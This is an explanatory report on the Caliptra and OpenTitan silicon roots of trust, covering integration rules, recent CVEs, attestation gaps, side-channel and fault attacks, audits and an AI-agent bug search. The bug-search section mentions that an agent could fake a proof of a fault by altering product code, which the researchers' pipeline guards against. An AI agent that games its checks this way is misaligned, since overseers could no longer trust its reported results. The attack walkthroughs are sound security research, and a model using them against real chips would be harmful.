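where H is the number of truly unpredictable bits in each sample, and 40 corresponds to a false-alarm rate of one in 2^40. A source with H = 0.5 needs a limit of 81. Caliptra's default is 41, which suits a source with H = 1. With the weaker source, the default would cause about a million times as many false alarms. Caliptra discards the rejected samples, so too strict a limit can stall the boot, while too loose a limit can let a failing source pass.

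CHIPS Alliance requires Caliptra's clock to come from an oscillator on the chip. An attacker with access to the board could stop or speed up an external clock, or disturb it for an instant so that the processor skips a security check. However, CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Integration Specification* (2025) also permits a stable external oscillator. An integrator that worked only from that document could miss the requirement.

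Caliptra must also restart from cold only when the rest of the chip does. If software could restart Caliptra alone, the measurement registers would be cleared while malicious firmware was still running elsewhere on the chip, and in passive mode that firmware could submit the hashes of genuine code. In subsystem mode, the chip must not do a warm reset until Caliptra and the control unit have both loaded firmware, because they may otherwise run whatever is in uninitialized memory.

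The memory has to keep its contents through a warm reset, or Caliptra cannot update its firmware without a full restart. It also needs protection from the rest of the chip, because another component could otherwise alter the code after Caliptra had checked it. CHIPS Alliance wants only Caliptra to be able to read or write the control unit's code memory until Caliptra permits its use.

Much of this protection depends on the bus labels that identify the sender of each request. Each component needs its own label, and the bus must deliver the labels unchanged. If two components can use the same label, a compromised one may be able to write to registers meant only for the other, such as those that receive the fuse values. CHIPS Alliance strongly recommends fixing the list of accepted labels in the hardware, or in the boot ROM before any replaceable firmware runs.

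The subsystem also takes many fixed settings from the surrounding chip, including the addresses of the fuse controller and the memory that holds new firmware. If an address is wrong, Caliptra may fail to start or read firmware from a location that other components can change.

Caliptra uses a signal to allow the control unit to run its firmware. The signal leaves the subsystem and returns through wiring that the chipmaker supplies. CHIPS Alliance expects the chipmaker to connect the output directly to the input, but a chipmaker that doesn't use Caliptra's core can drive the return wire with its own logic. A mistake here could let the control unit run firmware that Caliptra has not approved.

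Passive mode depends most on the chipmaker's honesty, because the surrounding chip measures its own code. The chipmaker must submit a hash of all code and settings that can change, but it also decides what counts as changeable and explains its choice in a statement of conformance. If it leaves something out, an attacker can change that part without affecting the attestation. CHIPS Alliance's threat table lists countermeasures against glitching, stolen secrets and old firmware, but its entry for false measurements from the surrounding chip has none.

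### Firmware that could change after the check

In August 2026 the Caliptra project disclosed a fault that depends on unprotected memory. OSV's *CVE-2026-11835* (2026) places the fault in the ROM code that, in subsystem mode, installs an update without a cold boot.

Caliptra's mailbox memory is smaller in this mode, so new firmware waits in a staging area elsewhere on the chip. The ROM should have used only the staging address that the designers set in hardware, but it accepted a different one without checking. If the firmware was in unprotected memory, an attacker who had already taken over the control unit could change it after Caliptra verified it and before Caliptra loaded it.

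Caliptra would then run the altered firmware but still report the original hash in its attestation, so a verifier would accept it. The altered firmware would presumably also get the genuine version's signing keys, since those keys depend on the recorded hash.

OSV rates the fault 5.7 out of 10. To exploit it, an attacker needs control of the control unit's firmware and access to memory that Caliptra can also reach. A chip that protects all such memory is safe even if its ROM contains the fault. One company's chip could therefore be vulnerable while another's, with the same Caliptra code, is safe. An attestation does not show how the chip protects its memory, so a customer would have to ask the chipmaker.

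If the chipmaker can restrict access to the memory through settings made early in the boot, it may be able to protect finished chips. Otherwise it has to rely on keeping attackers out of the control unit. Chipmakers with new designs also need to find out which ROM version is safe, because OSV lists 2.1.1 as both the last affected version and the fixed one.

### Commands with unchecked addresses

OSV's *CVE-2026-7328* (2026) describes a related fault, disclosed in July, in version 2.1.0 of the runtime firmware. Three commands, including one for decrypting data, accepted a bus address without checking whether the sender had permission to use it. An attacker able to send commands from inside the chip could use these three to put Caliptra out of service.

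The advisory calls any effect beyond loss of service "integration-specific", probably because Caliptra makes requests on the bus under its own label. If the chip lets Caliptra reach memory that the sender cannot, the sender might be able to affect that memory through Caliptra. If the chip limits Caliptra to the few addresses it needs, loss of service should be the only damage.

OSV gives this fault 6.8 out of 10, a higher score than the fault in the ROM. This fault is easier to exploit, but the vendor can fix it with a signed firmware update.

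Both faults affect only subsystem mode, in which Caliptra can start its own transfers over the bus. In passive mode, integrators must leave that connection unused, so they have fewer connections to get right.

### What does a Caliptra signature cover?

Large processors often have a separate security processor that runs the chipmaker's closed firmware. CHIPS Alliance expects a chip with Caliptra to have one too, and describes the two as "not hierarchical", with each responsible for different parts of the chip's security. So in passive mode, Caliptra records what that processor started with but does not supervise it.

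Suppose a customer rents a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the processor encrypts so that the server's operator cannot read it. The processor contains Caliptra in passive mode and a closed security processor. Before the customer sends any secrets, the two produce separate evidence:

1. At power-on, the chip's own ROM hashes the security processor's firmware and sends the hash to Caliptra. In a presentation, CHIPS Alliance (2025) describes the chip's own root of trust and Caliptra booting at the same time, with the former sending its measurements to the latter.
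2. The security processor creates the virtual machine, sets up memory encryption and hashes the machine's initial contents.
3. The customer sends a fresh random number and asks for evidence. Caliptra signs a report about the chip's firmware, and the security processor signs one about the virtual machine.

AMD's SEV-SNP technology, for example, produces the virtual machine's report this way. AMD's security processor signs it with a key that AMD certifies.

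| Statement to the customer | Where the information comes from | Whose key signs it |
|---|---|---|
| This is a genuine chip. | The vendor's manufacturing process | The vendor's certificate authority |
| Caliptra started with this firmware. | Caliptra's ROM and first mutable code | Caliptra's LDevID and FMC alias keys |
| The security processor started with this firmware. | The chipmaker's ROM | Caliptra's runtime alias key, in the certificate that lists the measurements |
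| The virtual machine started with this code, in encrypted memory. | The closed security firmware | The security processor's own key |

Caliptra has no information about the virtual machine. Its signature helps only indirectly, by identifying the closed firmware that produced the other report. If a bug in that firmware leaves some memory unencrypted, both signatures are still valid and every hash still matches.

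Caliptra can identify an accelerator's firmware, but if that firmware is closed, the customer has to trust the vendor's claim that the firmware keeps the model's weights away from other users.

Subsystem mode improves the third statement in the table. Caliptra checks the security processor's firmware against the signed manifest before approving it, so the customer no longer relies on the chipmaker's ROM alone for an accurate hash. But the firmware is still closed, and the fourth statement does not change.

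The customer also needs to know that both reports come from the same chip. Otherwise a dishonest operator could pair Caliptra's report from an updated server with a virtual machine's report from one that still has a known bug. A vendor could prevent this by having Caliptra's DICE Protection Environment certify the security processor's key. The customer could then follow a single chain from the vendor's certificate to the virtual machine.

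Such a chain would still start and end with the same company. The vendor certifies the chip at the top, Caliptra is the open part in the middle, and the vendor's closed firmware describes the virtual machine at the bottom.

An outside review can make the hash of closed firmware more useful. Under OCP S.A.F.E., an Open Compute Project program, approved security firms assess products and their firmware. Microsoft says these reviews complement Caliptra by providing assurance about the code behind the measurements. AMD was one of the first companies to try publishing a short audit report, for its Instinct MI300X accelerators. If a report includes the hash of the reviewed firmware, a customer can compare that hash with the one in an attestation. The customer then relies on the reviewers' judgment as well as the vendor's.

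### How Axiado connects Caliptra to its own engine

Axiado, which makes security and management chips for servers, has described how it combines Caliptra with its own security engine, the Secure Vault. In a demonstration, the Secure Vault ran the SPDM attestation protocol and used Caliptra for the chip's identity and attestation. The Axiado chip was the board's main root of trust and sent SPDM requests to a server with an AMD processor.

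This arrangement keeps the identity keys in the open block while the vendor's engine handles the protocol. But customers can configure the Secure Vault to bypass Caliptra and take the measurements itself, so a buyer cannot assume that Caliptra signs a chip's reports just because the chip contains it. The verifier has to require a certificate chain that comes from Caliptra.

Caliptra and the Secure Vault also have access to the same PUF. If someone could predict or read its output, both could be affected, so using one instead of the other would not necessarily help.

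### Who checks the chipmaker's work?

The main check is a trademark audit, which a product must complete before its maker can claim to use Caliptra, according to Keysight's *Caliptra Audits for OCP S.A.F.E. and CRA Readiness*. Many companies combine the audit with an OCP S.A.F.E. review. CHIPS Alliance's *Additional Resources* lists a trademark policy, an audit process and a guideline for the "Caliptra Compliant" brand among the project's governance documents.

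Outside firms carry out the audits, including the security company IOActive, which says in its *OCP S.A.F.E. Assessments* that it is approved to do them. The requirements also extend to the factory. Thales, which sells equipment for protecting keys, cites a Caliptra checklist that requires the chip's identity certificates to follow specified formats and use keys and algorithms that meet NIST's guidelines.

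Integrators may not change Caliptra's code, but they can set some options, such as which bus labels Caliptra accepts. In the subsystem's main settings file, they may change only the size of the control unit's ROM.

An audit is more valuable than a logo because the auditor can ask to see design files that customers never get. But the integration rules rely heavily on the chipmaker's own statements, and an auditor who accepted them without examining the wiring could miss the kind of mistake that made CVE-2026-11835 exploitable. The four companies that control the trademark license also have a conflict of interest, because they make chips themselves. Outside auditors reduce this problem but do not remove it.

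OpenTitan protects its name similarly. Its trademark policy allows anyone to use the name for the unmodified design or for certified, approved chips.

### Can a customer recognize an altered block?

A customer cannot tell from an attestation whether the Caliptra circuit in a chip is unmodified, because the hashes in the certificates cover firmware and settings but not the circuit. A chip with an altered circuit could run the official firmware and report the correct hash for it.

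The name in the identity certificate does not prove that a chip contains an unmodified Caliptra block either. CHIPS Alliance tells vendors to put "Caliptra 1.0 IDevID" in the name field, and the draft specification for version 2.1 still uses this text. The vendor's certificate authority writes the name, so it could write the same one for a modified block or for a chip without Caliptra.

A customer could send Caliptra commands and compare its responses with those of a simulation built from the public code. This might reveal an openly modified version or a careless mistake, but probably not a trojan with a secret trigger.

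A company that buys chips in large numbers can ask for the audit report, the statements of conformance and the results of the check that the final circuit matches the RTL. It can also ask which memory both Caliptra and the control unit can reach, since exposure to CVE-2026-11835 depends on this. Someone who rents a single server has much less leverage and usually has to rely on the cloud provider to ask.

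## How are the designs tested before and after manufacture?

Mistakes in a circuit or a ROM are permanent, so OpenTitan and Caliptra test their source code heavily before tape-out. A laboratory has also attacked finished OpenTitan chips, while the published attacks on Caliptra's post-quantum accelerator, Adams Bridge, used simulations or FPGAs.

### Simulation, coverage and formal proof

In a simulation test, an ordinary computer runs the RTL, feeds it inputs and compares the outputs with the right answers. This is slow, so engineers have to choose which situations to test. Saarinen (2025), in *Why “Adams Bridge” Leaks*, simulated Adams Bridge at about 3,200 clock cycles per second. At that speed, simulating one second of a 400 MHz chip's operation takes about 35 hours.

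Coverage measures how much of the design the tests have exercised. Code coverage is the share of the source's lines, branches and signals that at least one test has used. For functional coverage, engineers list situations that the tests should reach, such as a reset during a signature operation, and measure the share that the tests have reached. According to Google, OpenTitan's individual blocks and the complete Earl Grey design both exceed 90% on both measures, and more than 40,000 tests run every night. The nightly runs quickly show whether a change has broken something that used to work.

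A design can have high coverage and still contain errors. A line counts as covered even if no test would have noticed a wrong result, and functional coverage includes only the situations that engineers thought to list. Neither measure counts a check that nobody wrote, so tests could have run every line of Caliptra's debug-unlock code without revealing that it never compared the chip identifiers. The uncovered few percent may also be disproportionately important, because code that tests rarely reach often handles unusual errors, which an attacker may cause on purpose.

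In formal property verification, an engineer writes a rule, for example that software can never read a key slot, and a tool either proves that the rule holds for every possible input or produces a counterexample. Simulation cannot try every input even for small circuits. Two 32-bit inputs have 2^64 combinations, and trying a billion per second would take 585 years. But formal verification checks only the rules that someone thought to write, and the tools work less well on large circuits.

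Caliptra combines these methods. Bryankel describes a peer-reviewed validation plan for each release and says that independent firms carry out formal property verification. The plan also checks signals that pass between parts of the chip with different clocks or resets, where a value can arrive at the wrong moment. Bryankel does not name the firms, list the properties they proved or give coverage percentages, so readers must look for these in the reports that come with each release. Outside audits and automated searches such as *Mjolnir* (2026) look for bugs that the project's own tests missed.

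### Simulating a fault attack

Ordinary tests assume that the chip's gates work properly. Nasahl, Osorio and colleagues (2022), in *SYNFI*, presented a tool that shows designers what happens when an attacker makes some of them fail. It examines the netlist, because synthesis software may have deleted the redundant logic that detects faults. The analysis has four steps:

1. An engineer selects part of the circuit, its inputs and correct outputs, and the number of simultaneous faults to allow.
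2. SYNFI makes two copies of that part and changes gates in one of them. Replacing a NAND gate with an AND gate, for example, models a brief flip of its output.
3. It turns the two copies into a logical formula that is true only if their outputs differ and no alarm goes off.
4. A solver looks for a way to make the formula true. If it finds one, an attacker may be able to use that fault. If none exists, the circuit resists every fault of the specified kind.

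OpenTitan's AES block had no fault protection at the time, and a single fault was enough to break its security. One weak point was the counter that tracks AES's 10 to 14 rounds of encryption. A fault that makes the counter stop early can produce weakly encrypted output from which an attacker can calculate the key. Nasahl and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google or lowRISC, added protections, checked them with SYNFI and contributed them to the project. They did this before the RTL freeze of June 2023, when the design was still easy to change.

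SYNFI also confirmed some existing defenses. None of the faults it modeled let an attacker move the life-cycle controller from its production state to the debug state for returned chips. The lockstep comparison detected a fault in the processor's program counter.

These results depend on the chosen number and type of faults. A laser can disturb several neighboring gates at once, and a netlist does not show which gates will be neighbors on the chip. OpenTitan has since made this kind of analysis routine. lowRISC's *OpenTitan’s Pre-Silicon Security Simulation and Verification* describes a mix of commercial and open research tools that check for fault and side-channel weaknesses long before tape-out.

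### Attacking the finished OpenTitan chip

Fraunhofer AISEC's *Laboratory Security Evaluation of the OpenTitan Silicon Root of Trust* describes tests on engineering samples and production chips. The laboratory exposed the silicon by etching and milling away the package. It located the important circuits by detecting their photon emission, the faint light that transistors give off when they switch. It then measured side channels and tried to cause faults with lasers and electromagnetic pulses.

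The targets included the Ibex processor, the OTBN coprocessor, the memory and the cryptographic accelerators. For each, the laboratory tested whether an attacker could extract a key or make the chip deviate from its program. It assumed a very strong attacker with physical possession of the chip and advanced equipment.

The published summary gives few results and omits how many measurements the laboratory took, which attacks succeeded and how long they took. Fraunhofer AISEC's *Independent evaluation of the world's first open-source silicon Root of Trust (RoT)* says the work "led to several hardening measures" that benefit future tape-outs and deployments. The laboratory therefore probably found real weaknesses, and chips already sold may lack any fixes that need new silicon.

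Ledger Donjon's *Laser Fault Injection on the TROPIC01 Open-Source Secure Element* describes tests of a different open chip. Ledger's researchers used a laser to bypass a signature check and run their own firmware, but the chip's hardware-protected storage for secrets held up well. These results are more informative to a buyer than the OpenTitan summary because they show what the chip withstands, while the summary mainly shows that a competent laboratory examined OpenTitan.

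The laboratory, Fraunhofer AISEC, also had ties to the project. It worked with the design teams at Google, lowRISC and Nuvoton, used test firmware from lowRISC, and has joined the project as a testing partner. This access probably made the tests more thorough, but it means the public must rely on the partners to disclose what went wrong.

Outsiders can check some of the testing because the tools are public. OpenTitan's *Penetration Testing Framework* documents separate test programs for side channels, general faults, and faults in Ibex and OTBN. lowRISC's *OpenTitan's Physical Security Testing Framework* says the tools should give certification bodies and outside laboratories a reproducible method.

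Getting a suitable chip is harder. An FPGA copy of the design differs from the real chip in its power use and its response to faults. Earl Grey is not sold on the open market, and a chip taken from a Chromebook would presumably reject the test firmware because the chip's owner has not signed it.

### Reading keys from Adams Bridge's power use

Caliptra computes ML-DSA signatures in a hardware block called Adams Bridge, so an attacker who can measure the block's power use may learn something about the secret key. *Efficient CPA Attack on Hardware Implementation of ML-DSA* (Karabulut and Azarderakhsh, 2025) presented the first published attack of this kind.

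An ML-DSA signature includes a value that the signer computes, in simplified form, as

z = y + c × s1

where s1 is part of the secret key, y is a temporary secret, and c is a public value that changes with the message. Adams Bridge multiplies c and s1 one coefficient at a time, modulo 8,380,417. The attacker guesses a coefficient of s1, predicts how many bits of a register will flip for each known c, and compares the predictions with the measured power. The right guess matches best. There are only about 8.4 million candidates for each coefficient, so a computer can try them all.

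Karabulut and Azarderakhsh loaded an October 2024 version of Caliptra's signing hardware onto an FPGA and recovered secret coefficients from 10,000 traces, each a recording of the power used during one signature. Similar attacks on other hardware for the same algorithm had needed at least 66,000 traces. The coefficients belong to s1, a part of the secret key that has 1,792 coefficients at Caliptra's security level. An attacker who recovers all of them can work out the rest of the key and forge signatures.

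Two deliberate design choices made the attack easier. Adams Bridge added no fresh randomness to its signatures, so that a device would always produce the same signature for the same message. It also erased its registers after each operation, as the rules for cryptographic modules require. The attacker therefore knew the register started at zero and could predict which bits would flip.

The attack would be harder on a server. The attacker would have to pick out Adams Bridge's power use from that of a large processor and get thousands of different messages signed with the same key. The key that signs attestation reports is probably the easiest target, since the attacker can keep sending new random numbers to be signed. A verifier that also checks the elliptic-curve signature would still reject a forged report.

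#### The countermeasures

The version of Adams Bridge that Karabulut and Azarderakhsh attacked had no side-channel countermeasures, and its documentation did not claim any. By May 2025, Adams Bridge protected the multiplication they had targeted. Microsoft engineers had already presented countermeasures in October 2024, so the protection was not simply a response to the attack.

*Adam's Bridge Side-Channel Protection*, by Bisheh-Niasar and Microsoft's Emre Karabulut, describes two methods. (Merve Karabulut, who carried out the attack, is a different person.) Masking splits a secret into two random shares and computes on each separately, so neither share alone reveals the secret. Shuffling changes the order of the operations, so an attacker does not know which coefficient the chip is processing at a given moment.

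Adams Bridge masks the multiplication and the first stage of the inverse number-theoretic transform, which converts the result back into an ordinary polynomial. It only shuffles the later stages. Even this partial masking makes the design six times as large and signing 37% slower, according to Bisheh-Niasar and Karabulut.

To test the protection, they compared power traces for a fixed input with traces for random inputs. If the averages differ by more than a statistical threshold (a t-score of 4.5) at any moment, the power use depends on the data. Adams Bridge stayed below the threshold with one million traces. *Adams Bridge Accelerator* (Bisheh-Niasar, Karabulut and colleagues, 2026) also reports no first-order leakage (leakage visible at a single moment) in "critical datapaths" with up to a million traces.

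#### Is partial masking enough?

Saarinen ran a similar comparison on version 1.0 and found t-scores as high as 185 with only 11,000 traces. The two results conflict less than they seem to because Saarinen used a simulation, which has none of the electrical noise of a real measurement, and examined the whole signing process. The highest score came from the step that unpacks the secret key, which Adams Bridge does not mask. But he also found high scores inside the masked circuits and suspected bugs there. The designers have since changed some of those circuits.

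He did not recover a key and thinks extracting one might be difficult, because Adams Bridge processes many bits at once and each contributes little to the total power. He mainly objects to how the designers chose what to protect. They looked for operations that published attacks had exploited, but attack papers usually describe only the easiest attack. He recommends masking secrets throughout.

The designers also left key generation unmasked, reasonably arguing that correlation attacks need an input that varies. But Caliptra regenerates the same key every time it signs, so an attacker could record the process repeatedly and average out the noise. An attacker who had first studied an identical chip might then be able to exploit the averaged recording.

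Iskander and Kirah (2026), in *Partial Number Theoretic Transform Masking in Post-Quantum Cryptography (PQC) Hardware*, dispute the designers' estimate of how hard the unmasked stages are to attack. For ML-DSA, the designers count 2^46 possible inputs to one operation and 64 possible orders for each of the seven unmasked stages. Multiplying these gives

2^46 × 64^7 = 2^88

guesses. Iskander and Kirah argue that an attacker can combine information from different stages instead of guessing everything at once. Even with assumptions that favor the designers, they estimate between 2^59 and 2^63 guesses, at least 30 million times fewer. That is still a great deal of work, and they have not recovered a key from hardware. The designers do not appear to have answered this estimate publicly.

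According to *The 1-Bit Barrier is Universal* (Iskander and Kirah, 2026), Adams Bridge would have a stronger guarantee if it masked every stage and added fresh random numbers between stages. One observation of one wire would then reveal at most one bit, however many stages there were. The current design does not meet these conditions, but Iskander and Kirah stress that this does not prove it insecure, since another argument might still show that it is safe.

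Checking of the masked parts is also unfinished. Iskander (2026) analyzed all 30 masked modules for wires that might carry information about a secret. In one module, the analysis flagged 363 wires and proved 198 of them safe, leaving 165 for the designers to review.

*Drop-In Masked Modular Reduction for ML-DSA* (Karabulut and Azarderakhsh, 2026) proposes a replacement for one of the most resource-intensive masked circuits. The replacement is 12 times as fast, uses 87% fewer FPGA logic elements and showed no first-order leakage in more than a million traces. Smaller, faster circuits could allow the designers to mask more stages.

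Two-share masking is limited because an attacker can combine measurements of both shares. An unpublished draft, *ML-DSA-87* (2025), tested this attack in a simulation of a single multiplier. Six traces were enough to find the key value without masking, and about 10,000 were enough with it. An attacker who had studied the design beforehand could narrow the masked value to ten candidates with 50 traces. Attacks on real hardware would need many more traces because real measurements contain noise.

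OpenTitan plans to mask more of ML-DSA than Adams Bridge does. lowRISC's *A Side-Channel Hardened Hardware-Accelerated Implementation of ML-DSA in OpenTitan* describes a design that keeps sensitive values in two shares throughout the computation. The developers have formally verified the masking of the basic functions, but there is no finished chip to measure yet.

#### A forged signature made of zeros

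Saarinen also found a way a fault could defeat Adams Bridge's signature check. The accelerator returns 64 bytes, which the firmware compares with part of the signature, because an attacker could try to flip a single "valid" or "invalid" bit. But when a signature is malformed, the accelerator stops early and returns 64 zeros, so a forged signature with zeros in the right place would match.

Caliptra's developers had already added a firmware check for this case in March 2025. After Saarinen reported the problem, the project's security team agreed in May to mention it in the hardware documentation too. He notes that an attacker could use a fault to skip the new check, which would bring back the problem that the 64-byte comparison was meant to solve. He could not test this attack because the firmware was still unfinished.

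### Attackers who open the package

CHIPS Alliance's threat model for Caliptra assumes a capable attacker who can cause voltage and clock faults, apply electromagnetic pulses, measure power use and pour liquid nitrogen over the package. It excludes any attack that requires removing the package lid, which rules out most of the laser attacks that Fraunhofer AISEC tried on OpenTitan. For the most valuable secrets, it assumes the attacker also controls all the replaceable code on the chip, including Caliptra's own. It strongly recommends countermeasures against fault attacks and power analysis but doesn't require them, so two chips with the same Caliptra code may differ in how well they resist these attacks.

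The difference makes some sense because a thief can take a laptop home and work on its security chip for months, whereas a data center has guards and cameras. But those precautions do not protect a company that wants to keep its model weights secret from the server's operator, because the operator can take a processor to a laboratory. Extracting the UDS from one chip might be enough to forge a report and obtain the weights.

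### Does either project hold a certificate?

Neither Caliptra nor OpenTitan appears to have published a security certificate for its design. CHIPS Alliance leaves certification to each chipmaker. For OpenTitan, Fraunhofer AISEC advertises a laboratory certified at the highest level of Common Criteria, but that certificate covers the laboratory's site, not the chips tested there.

The two main certification schemes, FIPS 140-3 and Common Criteria, test different things. According to Saarinen's 2025 overview, FIPS 140-3 evaluations of post-quantum modules mostly check that the algorithms give correct answers and that the module meets a list of requirements. Side-channel tests are slowly becoming part of the higher levels. Common Criteria evaluators attack the product and score how much time, skill, knowledge and equipment the attack takes. The Common Criteria profile for security blocks inside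 larger chips requires them to resist attacks that score 31 points or more. Evaluators at that level would normally open the package, so a chipmaker would need physical protections that Caliptra does not provide.

The scoring can also count against an open design, as Huang suggested. In an example from Saarinen, an attack that takes an expert less than a week to find and less than a month to carry out scores 28 points. Four of these points are for access to sensitive design information. If that information were public, the same attack would score 24, which would put the chip one resistance level lower.

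## What have outside audits and bug reports found?

Microsoft hired the security company NCC Group to review Caliptra's firmware in August and September 2023, several months before version 1.0. Two consultants spent 30 person-days on the ROM, the first mutable code and the runtime. *Caliptra Security Assessment* (Kisliakov, Puncer Kugler and colleagues, 2023) lists 26 findings, with two rated high risk, five medium and six low. The other 13 were informational, such as misleading comments or code that a later change could make dangerous.

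One of the high-risk findings would have let an attacker run unsigned firmware. Caliptra's ROM checked new firmware with a hashing circuit that the rest of the chip could also use, and a lock was supposed to keep the two from using it at the same time. The ROM first checked whether anyone held the lock, then whether the surrounding SoC held it. If the lock was taken but the SoC did not have it, the ROM concluded that Caliptra did. An attacker in control of the SoC could exploit the moment between the two checks:

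1. The attacker takes the lock, and the ROM sees that it is taken.
2. The attacker releases the lock. The ROM sees that the SoC does not hold it and assumes that Caliptra does.
3. The attacker takes the lock again. The ROM requests a hash of the malicious firmware, but the attacker makes the circuit hash a genuine copy stored elsewhere in the same package.
4. The hash matches the signed value, so the ROM starts the malicious firmware.

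Caliptra's developers fixed this by moving the work to a separate hashing circuit that the rest of the chip cannot reach. The other high-risk finding was in the DICE Protection Environment, where adding a record for one component could change the signing keys of others. A component might then sign with a key that did not match its certificate.

NCC Group checked the fixes in October 2023 and found one more weakness, which is included in the 26. By October 13 the developers had fixed everything except one informational finding, whose risk they accepted. The review and fixes came early enough to correct the ROM before version 1.0.

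Only one finding involved memory corruption, and Kisliakov and colleagues attribute the low number largely to the use of Rust. The ROM keeps a log of measurements in a 1,024-byte area, and its check allowed a new entry to start at byte 1,020. A 60-byte entry would have overwritten 56 bytes of the next log. Rust normally prevents such errors, but this code was in an "unsafe" block, where the programmer takes over some of the compiler's checks. Caliptra had hundreds of these blocks, and the consultants did not have time to read them all.

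Kisliakov and colleagues were less impressed by Caliptra's defenses against fault attacks, which relied on extra software checks and random delays that developers had to add function by function. They compared this to "playing whack-a-mole" and recommended hardware defenses, such as sensors that detect a sudden change in voltage.

The review covered the circuit only where doing so helped explain the firmware. It also predates subsystem mode, so it offers little assurance about much of what Caliptra 2.x does.

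### How much the public sees of a S.A.F.E. review

NCC Group carried out the review under OCP S.A.F.E., the Open Compute Project's review scheme. The device maker chooses a reviewer from an approved list, according to *OCP S.A.F.E. Program*. The reviewer starts with a threat model, which describes what the device must protect and from whom. The reviewer then tests the device, reports faults to the maker and retests after the maker fixes them.

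The reviewer writes a full report, which is confidential according to IOActive (2026), and a signed, machine-readable short-form report. The short-form report gives a severity score for each finding and lists the maker, the device and the firmware's hash, so a verifier can match it to an attestation.

The short-form report gives the results after the fixes and the retest, so it may show little of what the reviewer first found. IOActive tells its customers that only they can submit the report to the Open Compute Project, and that they may delay or withhold it. If a product has no published report, an outsider cannot tell whether nobody reviewed it or the review went badly. Large cloud customers may still learn about unpublished findings under a non-disclosure agreement.

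Caliptra's 2023 review is unusually open because NCC Group published the full 71-page report as well as the short form. NCC Group's *Public Report* (2023) mentions that the company had helped define the testing methods for S.A.F.E., the review scheme, since May 2023. The scheme's rules therefore partly reflect the views of a company that sells the reviews, though this does not make the findings less credible.

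CHIPS Alliance described Caliptra as "OCP SAFE Audited" in its 2025 slides. A buyer should ask which version was audited, since an audit of version 0.9 covers little of the code in a new chip.

### Reporting a fault

OpenTitan asks researchers to report vulnerabilities privately, by encrypted email or through GitHub, and promises a first reply within three working days. Its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure (CVD) Policy* commits the project to publishing the details once it has dealt with the problem, but sets no deadline.

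Since September 2026, the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act has also required lowRISC to report vulnerabilities in OpenTitan that attackers are exploiting. Once lowRISC is reasonably certain that this is happening, it must warn the authorities within 24 hours and send an initial assessment within 72 hours. It must submit a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available.

In October 2023, the CVE Program authorized Caliptra to assign numbers to faults in its own code and publish them in the CVE catalog, an international list of publicly known vulnerabilities. Caliptra doesn't have to go through another organization, which speeds up publication, but the project also normally decides which of its faults get a number and how severe to rate them. The US government's vulnerability database, NVD, listed Caliptra's own severity score for CVE-2026-11835, the firmware-swapping fault in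 subsystem mode, but no assessment by NIST.

Keeping up with the advisories takes some effort. CHIPS Alliance lists ten repositories for Caliptra's circuits and software, each with a separate advisories page.

OpenPRoT adapted its draft disclosure policy from Caliptra's. The draft keeps serious vulnerabilities secret for at most 90 days, with 30 days for the project to write a fix and 60 for companies to distribute it. Companies that hold a trademark license and sell a product based on OpenPRoT can apply for early warning. The fix goes into the public code before the secrecy period ends, so developers must describe the change without revealing that it concerns security. An attacker who reads the code closely may still recognize the fix and have several weeks to exploit the vulnerability. The address of the early-warning list was still "tbd" in the draft.

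### Two faults in Caliptra's updatable firmware

Caliptra published two CVEs on June 23, 2026, both affecting runtime versions 2.0.0, 2.0.1 and 2.1.0.

CVE-2026-5818 let an attacker bypass a signature-based check in Caliptra. When a chip in subsystem mode updates the control unit's firmware without restarting, Caliptra must first verify the new version. The runtime called a function to do this but mishandled the result, so firmware that should have failed verification could still start. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-5818* (2026), a copy of the official record, gives the flaw a severity of 7.2 out of 10 and credits NVIDIA's offensive security team with finding it. Versions 2.0.2 and 2.1.1 fix it.

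An attacker needs high privileges to exploit CVE-2026-5818, but could gain a useful foothold by doing so. Exploiting CVE-2026-11835 requires control over the control unit's firmware, among other conditions. An attacker might have been able to use the first fault to exploit the second on a chip with unprotected memory and version 2.1.0 of both the ROM and the runtime.

CVE-2026-6458 is a fault in how Caliptra's firmware handles AES-GCM, an encryption method that adds a tag to each message so the receiver can detect changes. Caliptra can process a long message in pieces, updating the tag as it goes. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-6458* (2026) explains that if the message had no additional unencrypted data attached, the firmware failed to save the tag's state after the first piece. The final tag did not cover that piece, so an attacker could alter the piece without changing the tag.

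A correct implementation at the other end would calculate a different tag and reject even an unaltered message. The alteration would therefore go unnoticed mainly where the same faulty code also checked the tag, as when a chip encrypts data for its own later use.

### What AI agents found

*Mjolnir*, published in November 2026, describes a wider search of Caliptra, OpenTitan and OpenPRoT, the three current open-source projects. The researchers used AI agents, which are language models that can search code, run tools and act on the results over many steps.

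A general-purpose bug finder does poorly on a root of trust because much of the code looks strange on purpose. For example, OpenTitan stores "true" and "false" as 0x739 and 0x1d4 instead of 1 and 0, so that flipping one bit cannot turn one into the other. It also repeats some checks in case an attacker makes the processor skip the first. An agent that doesn't know this may report the repeated check as a mistake and overlook a place where the second check is missing. The researchers therefore gave the agents a threat model of up to 90 lines for each project. The search works like this:

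1. One agent studies the whole project and summarizes its boot stages, its trusted and untrusted inputs, and its deliberate oddities.
2. A separate agent reads each source file and reports possible faults. Another agent merges the duplicates.
3. A skeptical agent tries to refute each report and closes those that the code does not support.
4. For each surviving report, an agent writes a test that triggers the fault in the project's own simulator or test system. An automatic check looks for changes outside the test code, since an agent could otherwise "prove" a fault by breaking the product.
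5. The skeptical agent reviews the test and its output.

The project's maintainers then judged what was left, although for some sets of results they judged only a sample. They confirmed 64 findings as previously unknown security-relevant bugs:

| Target | Lines of code | Confirmed findings |
|---|---|---|
| Caliptra runtime firmware | 12,500 | 37, from nine runs with three models |
| Caliptra control unit's ROM and protocols | 12,800 | 9 |
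| Caliptra DICE Protection Environment | 14,300 | 0 |
| OpenTitan ROM_EXT | 1,300 | 3 |
| OpenTitan Earl Grey, top-level RTL | 23,500 | 5 |
| OpenPRoT services | 7,800 | 10 |

The threat models seem to have helped. When the agents used Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash with a threat model, the maintainers accepted all 24 of their findings in Caliptra's runtime. Without the threat model, the maintainers accepted 76%. They accepted between 67% and 79% of the findings from a single Gemini 3.8 Flash agent that had no other agents to check its work.

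To estimate how many faults the agents miss, the researchers also ran them on the March 2026 release of Caliptra's core firmware. The developers had since fixed 34 security-relevant bugs in that release, all after Google had finished collecting the models' training data. Together, the agents found 17 of these bugs with Gemini 4 Argon and 10 with Gemini 3.8 Flash. The best single agent found 12 with Argon and 7 with Flash.

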